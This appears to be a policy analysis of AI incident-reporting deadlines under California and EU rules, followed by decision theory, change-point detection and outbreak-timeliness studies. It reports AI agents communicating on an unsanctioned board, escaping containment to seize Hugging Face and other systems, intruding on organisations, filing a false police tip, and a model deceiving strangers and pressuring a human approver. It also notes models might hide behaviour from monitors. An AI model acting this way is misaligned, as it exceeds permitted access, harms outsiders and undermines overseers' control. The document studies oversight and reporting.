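On the evidence available by September, the case for a duty to report was reasonable but far from certain. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings on falsified transcripts, and the legislators at the hearing may not have been thinking about deception. Their briefing paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the one category that might have applied.

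The deception test also creates a timing problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August. METR's staff first worked at OpenAI's offices from 29 to 31 July and returned twice in August to clear up open questions and obtain more complete data. A company that waited for firm evidence of deception before deciding whether to report could easily have missed the deadline.

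### Europe's answer

Applied to the Hugging Face breach, the EU's categories of serious incident give the following results.

| Type of harm | Facts | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No lasting disruption reported, and a platform for sharing models may not count as critical | Very unlikely |
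| Breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | Agents copied private data, which matters here if it included personal data | Possible |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents copied private code and took over production systems | Arguable |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (in the Code of Practice) | Agents gained administrator-level access at another company | Yes |

The Code's category fits best, and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. The five-day deadline for such breaches would have fallen on 25 July. If the event counted only as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, the deadline would have been 4 August.

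OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that it was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. One reason is the Act's exemption for pre-market testing. The prototype, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release, but some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If OpenAI had been testing only the prototype, its lawyers would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

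It is less clear that OpenAI's other known filing in Brussels was required. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and on 7 September the European Commission confirmed receiving a serious incident report about the takeover. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the event doesn't obviously fit the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to call agents' messages on a dormant wiki serious harm to property.

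Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, was discussing the wiki, not Hugging Face, so he may not disagree with Bastians and Herbosch about either case. But his narrow reading of the harm categories could also be used to argue against a report on Hugging Face, at least under the Act itself. He suggests that OpenAI filed partly because the Code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and partly because the company had just promised to disclose more.

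Even after a developer files a report, the public may not be able to tell whether it met the deadline. The Commission would not say when it received the wiki report or under which article OpenAI had submitted it. Hennis cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

### When the clock should have started

The dates so far assume that OpenAI discovered the problem on 19 or 20 July, but its staff had seen parts of it much earlier.

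METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had used such a board before. OpenAI's technical report dates the earliest message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used shared information to reach the internet.

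There are several dates on which a reporting clock could have started:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Responders had traced an alert to agents using the board and probing the network during a test | 30 June | 12 July |
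| 5 July | Responders had found that an internal service was compromised at administrator level | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 23 July | 4 August |

Under SB 53, the earliest defensible start for the reporting clock is probably 20 July, and only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Nothing staff knew in May amounted to one. If the rule were instead triggered by a reasonable belief that a model had got past its containment, the clock would have started on 27 June at the latest, and arguably in May.

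I find 5 July the most instructive date. By then the responders had found unauthorised accounts and other changes that gave agents control of the service meant to limit their outside access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A reporting deadline of 72 hours from the discovery would have fallen on 8 July, the day before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline, while a 15-day deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended.

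A 72-hour deadline might not have protected Hugging Face. An official who received the report on 8 July would have had a few hours to understand it, and OpenAI believed that it had fixed the problem. A duty to report might have helped more by making somebody senior look at the facts. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. If the on-call staff had needed to ask whether the event was reportable, the question might have reached those leaders before the tests resumed.

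OpenAI's engineers knew about the message board weeks before its leaders did, and SB 53 doesn't settle whose knowledge counts as "discovery" by the company. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, poor internal communication can delay a company's reporting deadline.

Nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own response. It could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Still, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing missed warnings, and it conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

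### What one disclosure did at another company

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar events, and by the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The earliest incidents dated from April.

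Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left the partner's environment connected to the internet, so these were not escapes in the same sense. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. But one model continued after recognising that its target was real, and its runs reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

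Anthropic notified its partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed that an AI model had broken into its systems. They found out because another developer had disclosed a break-in at a different organisation.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a report can help other developers. The information Anthropic needed had been in its files since April, and it took two days to find once OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look. It is only one case, and Anthropic might have found the intrusions later anyway, but the company says it began the review in response to OpenAI's incident.

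The benefit came from publication, though, not from a report to a regulator. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential notice with California's emergency office, Anthropic might never have heard about it. If OpenAI had publicly disclosed the events of late May immediately, Anthropic could in principle have started its search eight weeks sooner. But it is hard to know whether a brief notice about agents leaving each other messages would have prompted it to check 141,006 test runs, as the hack of a well-known platform did.

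The quick search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic had used AI agents to look for relevant records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR to review found the set that contained this intrusion. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a second scan by Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first scan therefore had an extremely low positive predictive value for incidents this severe. For that reason, a legal trigger can't simply be "any sign that a model reached the internet", though a company can reasonably start an internal search that way.

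Anthropic had not noticed the intrusions because its monitoring mostly focused on other activities. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

California's law almost certainly didn't require a report on any of the four. Nobody was hurt, and nothing Anthropic found suggests that the models were deceiving it, though it had itself misinformed them about their surroundings. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's. In Europe, unauthorised access to three organisations' systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. A developer bound by the Code's timetable would have had five days to report, from 24 July to 29 July,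 the day before Anthropic published.

### Government and police websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a different set of cases, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access code, and evaded the limits on its own web tool. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions and judged their impact minimal.

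The form case seems to be the visa application case that prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that the model was supposed to stop before submitting the forms. Anthropic gave few details and didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. Without dates for the submission and its discovery, outsiders can't tell whether the State Department heard about it after days or months.

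The dates are better documented in the Philadelphia case. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. A spam filter stopped the tip, the Associated Press reported in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and the police made the incident public two days later.

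The police therefore waited 81 days for Anthropic to notify them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic discovered it after 18 September and notified the police less than 19 days later. A 72-hour deadline from discovery might have cut the total by about two weeks, but the police would still have waited more than two months.

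No reporting law covered this case. A false tip that a spam filter catches injures nobody and damages no property, and the model wasn't deceiving its developer. It may not even have been disobeying, because Anthropic had asked it to perform tasks on live websites. Even a much broader law wouldn't necessarily need to cover the case, since one false tip is only a nuisance. But a thousand could waste a lot of detectives' time, and a regulator that received no reports of single cases would have trouble noticing the pattern.

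### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the remaining incident itself. In July it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Liu and Gold of CNN reported that it had used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute had never before seen a model use social engineering (manipulating people) to pressure a human approver during an unsanctioned task.

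The institute published its first report on 4 August. On 23 October it published a further investigation, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The public therefore learned of the episode within five weeks and had a fuller analysis about eleven weeks after the first report.

The deception in this case is clearer than in the Hugging Face case, but California's legal test handles it worse, because the law counts only deception of the developer and the model lied to strangers. Anthropic, the developer, wasn't running the test, so it could learn of the incident only from the institute or by checking its own records. The institute had also allowed internet access, so the model didn't have to escape, and a rule that defined incidents as breakouts from a closed environment would miss this one too.

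The authority had done the testing itself, so there was no reporting delay. Such testing covers only the models and situations that a government chooses to test, but here a few dozen runs gave officials direct knowledge of a kind of behaviour that no existing law would have required a developer to report.

### The measured delays

In each case with usable dates for both stages, the developer took longer to detect the incident than to publish it after detection. Anthropic took at least 85 days to detect the earliest of its three intrusions and then 6 days to publish. These figures probably overstate how quickly developers act after detection, because they come from companies that decided to disclose, most of them after OpenAI's case had become front-page news. They also depend on what counts as detection. If OpenAI detected its problem when an internal team saw forbidden internet access in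 late May, it took about 55 days to warn Hugging Face, instead of one.

Where only the month of an event is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible interval.

| Incident | Found by | Onset to developer's detection | Detection to private notice | Detection to publication | Notice to authorities | Rule that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 11 days | 1 day | 2 days | EU AI Office and law enforcement, dates unknown | California: no, according to its emergency office. EU: probably, with 5 days under the Code |
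| German wiki | Unknown; Reuters made it public | Unknown | Unknown | Weeks | European Commission, by 7 September | EU: doubtful |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days | Unknown | California: no. EU: possibly, under the Code |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | 182 to 242 days | Unknown | 9 to 39 days | Unknown | California: no. EU: possibly, under the Code |
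| Visa forms | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | White House and the agency, by 9 October | None; the White House's demand came afterwards |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | More than 62 days | Less than 19 days | Less than 21 days | Police, 81 days after onset | None |
| UK institute's test | UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 4 to 34 days from onset | The institute is itself a government body | None |

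## The trade between speed and false alarms in theory

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody could have been sure what the signs meant, and anyone who reported them would have risked a false alarm. Decision theory and statistics can help determine how much evidence to wait for before reporting. Their results come from proofs and simulations, so they hold only when their assumptions do, and several of those assumptions are false for AI models.

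### How sure a reporter should be

Suppose a developer finds an event that may be serious and puts the probability at p. If it reports a harmless event, the false report costs F, mostly in staff time. If it stays silent about a serious one, the miss costs M, the harm that a report would have prevented. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of silence is p × M, so the developer should report when

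p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false report (F = 1, M = 50), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the developer can start with a brief notice, for which F is only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

Doctors have long used this rule. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer developed it to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good choices. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the same rule for computer classifiers and notes that acting on the less likely possibility can be right. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

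The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a person's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Any standard of proof in a reporting law implies a ratio of this kind, whether or not lawmakers had one in mind.

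| Probability required before reporting | Implied cost of a miss, relative to a false report |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 50 times as high |
| 10% | 9 times as high |
| 20% | 4 times as high |
| 50% | The same |
| 90% | One-ninth as high |

California's test for deceptive models does not specify how sure a developer must be that the deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer's lawyers advise reporting only when the event more likely than not meets the definition, they treat a missed incident as no worse than an unnecessary report. In the earlier example of four disputed elements, they would advise against reporting, although the 24% chance of a reportable incident is twelve times the 2% threshold. Lawmakers could fix this without changing the definition by requiring a report whenever an event has a realistic chance of meeting it.

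Nobody has measured F or M for AI incidents, but the threshold is far below "more likely than not" across a wide range of values. It is 9% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false report, and 0.2% if a miss is 500 times as bad.

A better objection is that the developer can investigate before reporting. Suppose one more day of work would settle whether an event is serious, and a day's delay in reporting a serious event does harm D. If the event has probability p of being serious, waiting has an expected harm of p × D, so the developer should report immediately only if p is above F / (F + D), where F is the harm from a false alarm. With F = 1 and D = 10, the threshold is about 9%, so a developer with a 5% suspicion should spend the day investigating. But if it can send a brief notice that does only 0.1 of harm, the threshold for immediate notice falls to about 1%. Real investigations often take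 longer than a day, which strengthens the case for early notice.

The developer's estimate of p can also be badly wrong if it comes straight from a monitor. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the share of bad cases changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on test transcripts, half of them bad, and the monitor gives a new transcript a 90% chance of being bad. If only 1 in 1,000 transcripts is bad in real use, the correct figure is about 0.9%, which is above the 0.2% threshold for a brief notice but below the 2% threshold for a full report.

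### Detecting a change in a stream of counts

Many warning signs mean little on their own. A developer's monitors might flag two transcripts in a typical week because a model tried to get around a restriction, and nearly all such transcripts may be harmless, so the developer needs to know whether the rate has risen. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain that wanting to detect a change quickly tends to make people "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays.

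The standard method is the cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each week, the developer updates a running score W:

W(this week) = max(0, W(last week) + z)

The method raises an alarm when the score W reaches a fixed level h. The week's evidence, z, is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the week's count if the rate has risen divided by its probability if the rate hasn't. High counts raise the score and low counts lower it. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of low counts can't lower it so far that it hides a later rise in the rate.

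Suppose the average rises from 2 flags a week to 4, and the flags follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. Then z equals 0.69 times the week's count, minus 2, so the score rises in any week with three or more flags. Setting h to the logarithm of 52, or 3.95, guarantees an average of at least 52 weeks between false alarms. In this invented run, the rate doubles after week 3:

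| Week | Flags | z | Score W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.16 | 3.01 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.61 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.47 | 3.86 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.77 | 4.64 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth week after the change. No single week would have been convincing evidence of a change, since even at the old rate a week with six or more flags occurs about once every 60 weeks.

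Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are close to the best possible. Lorden looked at the average delay in the worst case, whatever the data before the change and whenever it happens. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches

delay = log(average time between false alarms) / information per week

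The information per week is the average value of z after the change, which is 0.77 in this example. Allowing one false alarm a year gives a delay of log(52) / 0.77, or about 5 weeks, and allowing one a decade gives log(520) / 0.77, or about 8 weeks. The formula is a first-order approximation, and a closer calculation gives roughly 3.5 and 6 weeks. By either method, cutting false alarms tenfold adds only about 3 weeks of delay.

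The size of the change matters much more. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes, the average delay is long for faint changes and short for large ones. The same formula gives these delays when the rate starts at 2 flags a week:

| New weekly average | Information per week | Delay at one false alarm a year | Delay at one a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
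| 3 | 0.22 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 4 | 0.77 | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 2.59 | 1.5 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Pooling counts from several companies speeds up detection if all their rates rise, but slows it if only one does. Suppose ten developers each have 2 flags a week. If all their rates double, the pooled count rises from 20 to 40 and the delay drops to about half a week. If only one developer's rate doubles, the pooled count rises from 20 to 22 and detection takes about 41 weeks. An authority that tracked each company separately, allowing each chart one false alarm a decade, would catch that case in about 8 weeks, with one false alarm a year overall. It should probably track both pooled and separate counts, but none of the current laws provides counts for each company.

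The cost rule also has a version for streams of data. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Karunamuni and Zhang) describes a result by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, who assumed that a change is equally likely to begin in any period. The best policy is then to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that a change has occurred passes a fixed level. In effect, the reporter updates p with each week's data and compares it with a threshold. Shiryaev's method requires an estimate of how often changes happen, which AI developers don't yet have. Page's rule doesn't need that estimate, but it needs the old rate and a guess at the new one.

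### A comparison on simulated outbreaks

Real health data are messier than a Poisson stream because they vary with the day of the week, the season and holidays. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested how well algorithms in practical use handle these patterns. They simulated daily counts of symptoms and complaints such as diarrhoea, insect bites and flu-like illness. Their 16 types of series represented the more than 12,000 that Public Health England, then the national health agency, checked every day.

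For each type they generated 100 series of seven years. They then added an outbreak of about three weeks to the last 49 weeks of each series, and repeated the exercise with four sizes of outbreak. They compared two of the agency's own algorithms, RAMMIE and Farrington Flexible, with four variants of EARS, a system developed at the CDC. They measured:

- the share of outbreaks that set off at least one alarm
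- sensitivity, here the share of outbreak days with an alarm
- specificity, here the share of other days without one
- timeliness, the fraction of the outbreak that had passed before the first alarm

The false alarm rates below are calculated from the average specificities. The last column converts them into the number of days with false alarms, out of the roughly 322 days in each series without an added outbreak.

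| Algorithm | Specificity | False alarm rate | False alarm days per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 98.1% | 1.9% | 6 |
| EARS-NB | 96.9% | 3.1% | 10 |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 4.7% | 15 |
| EARS-C1 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 25 |
| EARS-C2 | 83.4% | 16.6% | 53 |
| EARS-C3 | 81.2% | 18.8% | 61 |

All the algorithms were very likely to detect the largest outbreaks. They missed many more of the smallest, and Farrington Flexible did worst on those. EARS-C1 and EARS-C2 were the fastest, though RAMMIE was about as fast except on the smallest outbreaks. Among the three algorithms with the fewest false alarms, RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks and typically did so two to three days sooner. Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity because, once it had detected an outbreak, it kept raising alarms day after day.

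RAMMIE was two or three days faster than Farrington Flexible but raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. If these averages held across all 12,000 series, officials would face about 560 false alarms a day with RAMMIE and about 230 with Farrington Flexible. Public Health England used the alarms only as a first filter and acted on a small share of them after a risk assessment.

The two algorithms also differ in more than their thresholds. Farrington Flexible was designed for weekly data, so Noufaily and colleagues ran it on seven-day totals, which blur a sudden rise. A daily version might detect outbreaks sooner without more false alarms. None of the six algorithms is exactly Page's rule, so the study illustrates the trade-off but doesn't test Lorden's formula. The timeliness score also treats a missed outbreak as the slowest possible detection, so it doesn't distinguish algorithms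 that detect outbreaks late from those that miss them.

The study's positive predictive values, all above 97%, are misleading because every simulated series contained an outbreak. Values from real data can be lower. In *Monitoring sick leave data for early detection of influenza outbreaks*, Duchemin, Bastard and colleagues (2021) found that alerts from French sick-leave records came an average of 2.5 weeks before those from the standard flu system. In their regional results, only 58% of the alerts matched an outbreak, although their abstract gives 86%.

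### Which AI events these methods suit

Developers can monitor counts of flagged model behaviour in much the same way. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed model for properties such as safety or refusals, and raising an alarm when the pattern of scores changes. Developers could respond to an alarm with human review or by suspending a feature.

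The simple formulas assume a stable baseline and independent events. But a new model, a better monitor or a surge in users can each change the number of flags without any change in danger. Developers can correct for usage by counting flags per thousand runs, but they would need to re-estimate the baseline after each major update. Flags also come in clusters. When about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board, one flaw in a test environment could have produced hundreds of flags in a day. Counting affected environments would be safer than counting transcripts. The formulas also assume that the model doesn't react to the monitor, so a model that got better at hiding its behaviour could lower the count while becoming more dangerous.

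In a test on AI output, detectors were much slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treated the moment when a language model starts making things up as a change in a stream of tokens, the word fragments that models produce. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the change, which they did in fewer than a third of cases. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

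Itkin traced most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. Under Lorden's formula, halving the information doubles the delay, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold adds only a fixed amount to it. Developers who want earlier warnings should therefore put more effort into improving their monitors than into adjusting alarm levels.

For very rare events, the cumulative-sum rule nearly becomes a rule about single cases. Suppose a model escapes its test environment about once a year, and the developer wants to detect a rise to once a fortnight. With h at 3.95, one escape doesn't raise the alarm, but a second within four weeks does. The rarer the event, the fewer cases it takes to raise the alarm. An event that has never happened before has no baseline, so the formula can't be used.

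The worst AI incidents are likely to be of this kind. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented, so there was no record of similar breaches for a chart to track. In such cases only the cost rule applies, and the developer has to estimate p by judgment. The estimate will be rough, but it only has to show whether p is above a low threshold. In the invented Friday-night case, if the engineer who opens the alert on Sunday sees even a 10% chance of real damage to an outsider, the developer should report that day under the 2% threshold, three days before the security team reaches its conclusion.

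### When reports crowd each other out

The cost rule treats F as fixed, which is reasonable as long as officials can read every report. When they can't, each false report also takes time from another report that might be important. If that other report has a 10% chance of being important, and missing an important report does 50 units of damage, the false report does an extra 5 units of damage. This raises F from 1 to 6 and the threshold from about 2% to 11%. A brief notice that takes a tenth of the time to read does a tenth of the damage, so its threshold rises only to about 1.2%. Overload therefore strengthens the case for short notices. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a similar scheme for industrial processes, in which the first alarm only speeds up data collection until staff withdraw the alarm or stop the process.

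Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens when penalties lead to too much reporting. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is criminal, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and investigates harder when laundering seems more likely. It fines the bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but never for an unnecessary report.

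If fines are low, the bank doesn't bother to monitor transfers. Moderate fines can lead it to monitor them and report only suspicious ones. If fines are very high, it reports everything, and the government catches no more launderers than it would with no reports. Suppose that 10% of transfers are criminal and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A reported transfer then has a 50% chance of being criminal if the bank reports selectively, but only a 10% chance if it reports everything. In Takáts's equations, the government catches less than a quarter as many launderers when the bank reports everything as when it reports selectively.

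Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, because every report reduces the value of the others. In the model, fines should even fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating more intensively. That makes the bank more likely to be caught failing to report, and so more inclined to report everything.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that American fines and reports rose while money laundering prosecutions fell, which fits the model but could have other causes. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure to report therefore doesn't have to produce only poor reports, at least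 when it comes from inspectors who look at how a bank decides what to report.

AI authorities are far from this kind of overload. In the earlier invented example, even the looser trigger produced only 215 reports a year, or about four a week, which a small team could read. Developers also have a stronger motive than banks to stay silent, because they would be reporting misconduct by their own models. The state penalties are too small relative to a large developer's revenue to push it to report everything. Overload would be a real risk if lawmakers tied the trigger to raw monitor alerts, like the 9.2 million from Anthropic's first scan.

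Takáts's result also depends on the government learning nothing from a report except that the bank filed one. A developer's notice could include its estimate of the probability that the event is serious, and officials could then read the notices with the highest estimates first. If the estimates were honest, a developer could report an event it thought 2% likely to be serious without delaying officials' review of another developer's report at 60%. None of the three state laws requires such an estimate.

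## How quickly a report must arrive to prevent harm

How long a developer should investigate before reporting depends on how much harm each day of delay does, and so far the figures for that harm have been made up. Epidemiologists can estimate it for infectious diseases because health agencies record when patients fell ill and when reports about them arrived. They measure the delays from these records, but they use a model to estimate how many infections a faster report would have prevented, so that estimate depends on assumptions about how the disease spreads and what officials do next.

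### Six diseases in the Netherlands

In *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control* (2015), Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues calculated how many of the infections that follow from a case have already happened by the time local health officials learn of that case. They used Dutch records, mostly from 2003 to 2011, for hepatitis A, hepatitis B, measles, mumps, pertussis (whooping cough) and shigellosis (a bacterial infection of the gut). Counting infections instead of days let them compare diseases that spread at different speeds. A ten-day delay is short for hepatitis A, which typically takes four weeks to pass from one person to the next, but long for shigellosis, which typically takes five days.

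The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how long after catching the disease a patient infects other people.
2. Estimate how long after the infection the report arrives, by adding the time until symptoms appear to the delay between symptoms and report.
3. For each day, multiply the share of the patient's onward infections that normally happen that day by the probability that no report has arrived yet. The sum over all days is the first-generation share.
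4. Do the same for the infections passed on by the people whom the patient infected. This gives the second-generation share.

For example, if 10% of onward infections normally happen on a given day and officials still haven't heard about 60% of patients by then, that day adds 6 percentage points to the share.

Bonačić Marinović and colleagues test whether reports arrive early enough to shrink an outbreak. They multiply the share of infections a patient causes before the report by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one patient infects if nobody intervenes. If the result is below 1, each case leads to less than one new case on average and the outbreak shrinks. They assume that officials stop all further spread the moment the report arrives. No health service can do that, so the results are an upper limit on what faster reporting could achieve.

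The first-generation share was between 82% and 96% for all six diseases, so by the time officials heard about a patient, isolating only that patient would achieve almost nothing. Even if every report arrived on the day symptoms began, isolating patients would control only shigellosis, because people with the other five diseases infect too many others before they feel ill.

Officials can do more by tracing the patient's contacts and stopping them from infecting others. For measles, the median reporting delay was 9 days, the second-generation share was 0.423 and R was 8. Each contact who caught measles had therefore infected about 3.4 people (8 × 0.423) before officials heard about the patient. This number must be below 1 to control the disease, which would require cutting the median delay to 5 days.

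This test is lenient because it assumes that the report also prevents many of the original patient's own infections. A stricter test assumes that it prevents none of them, and requires R × R × the second-generation share to be below 1. For measles this product is 27, and control would require a median delay of 2 days. The actual requirement lies between the two tests, probably nearer the stricter one, because the first-generation shares are so high.

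| Disease | Median delay (days) | R | Second-generation share | R × share | Median delay needed, generous test | Median delay needed, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 8.6 | 3.33 | 14.5% | 0.5 | 17 days | 8 days |
| Hepatitis B | 14.7 | 1.75 | 45.6% | 0.8 | 42 days | 1 day |
| Mumps | 9.0 | 5.5 | 27.3% | 1.5 | 8 days | 3 days |
| Measles | 9.0 | 8 | 42.3% | 3.4 | 5 days | 2 days |
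| Shigellosis | 14.6 | 3.5 | 83.6% | 2.9 | 3 days | 1 day |
| Pertussis | 40.8 | 5.5 | 81.7% | 4.5 | 4.5 days | Not possible |

Reports of hepatitis A took about as long as reports of measles, but they were very nearly fast enough to pass even the strict test. Adding up the typical intervals shows roughly why. A measles report arrives about 20 days after the patient is infected, and the patient's contacts typically infect others around day 23. A hepatitis A report arrives around day 37, but the contacts don't typically infect others until about day 55, which leaves officials more than two weeks to find them.

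Pertussis reports arrive around day 50, well after the contacts have typically infected others. Part of the delay is probably because the symptoms are vague, so patients and doctors are slow to recognise them. Faster reporting alone can't solve the problem, because even if every report arrived on the day symptoms began, the second-generation share would still be 6.7%, and 5.5 × 5.5 × 0.067 is about 2.

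The benefit of reporting a day sooner also varies by disease. Cutting the median delay by one day would reduce the second-generation share by 13% for measles and 10% for hepatitis A, but by less than 1% for pertussis. Bonačić Marinović and colleagues conclude that small improvements are worthwhile when reports already arrive nearly in time, but not when they arrive far too late.

### Missing reports and other defences

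These figures assume that somebody reports every case. An unreported patient goes on infecting people without interruption, so if u is the proportion of cases that go unreported, the share becomes

adjusted share = share × (1 − u) + u

If every measles report arrived on the day symptoms began, the second-generation share would fall to 0.6%. But if 20% of cases went unreported, the adjusted share would be about 20.5%. Multiplying that by 8 gives 1.6, so the outbreak would still grow. Even with same-day reports, measles control can tolerate at most 12% underreporting on the generous test and, by the same formula, only about 1% on the strict test. The limit on the generous test is also 12% for pertussis, 18% for mumps and 29% for hepatitis A. A health agency that misses a fifth of measles cases would therefore gain more from finding them than from speeding up the reports it already gets.

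Other defences can make up for slow reports. With an R of 8 and no contact tracing, 87.5% of people must be immune to stop measles from spreading. Dutch reporting speeds and perfect tracing would lower that to about 81%. For hepatitis A, they would lower it from 70% to about 21%, because reports arrive early enough for tracing to prevent much of the spread.

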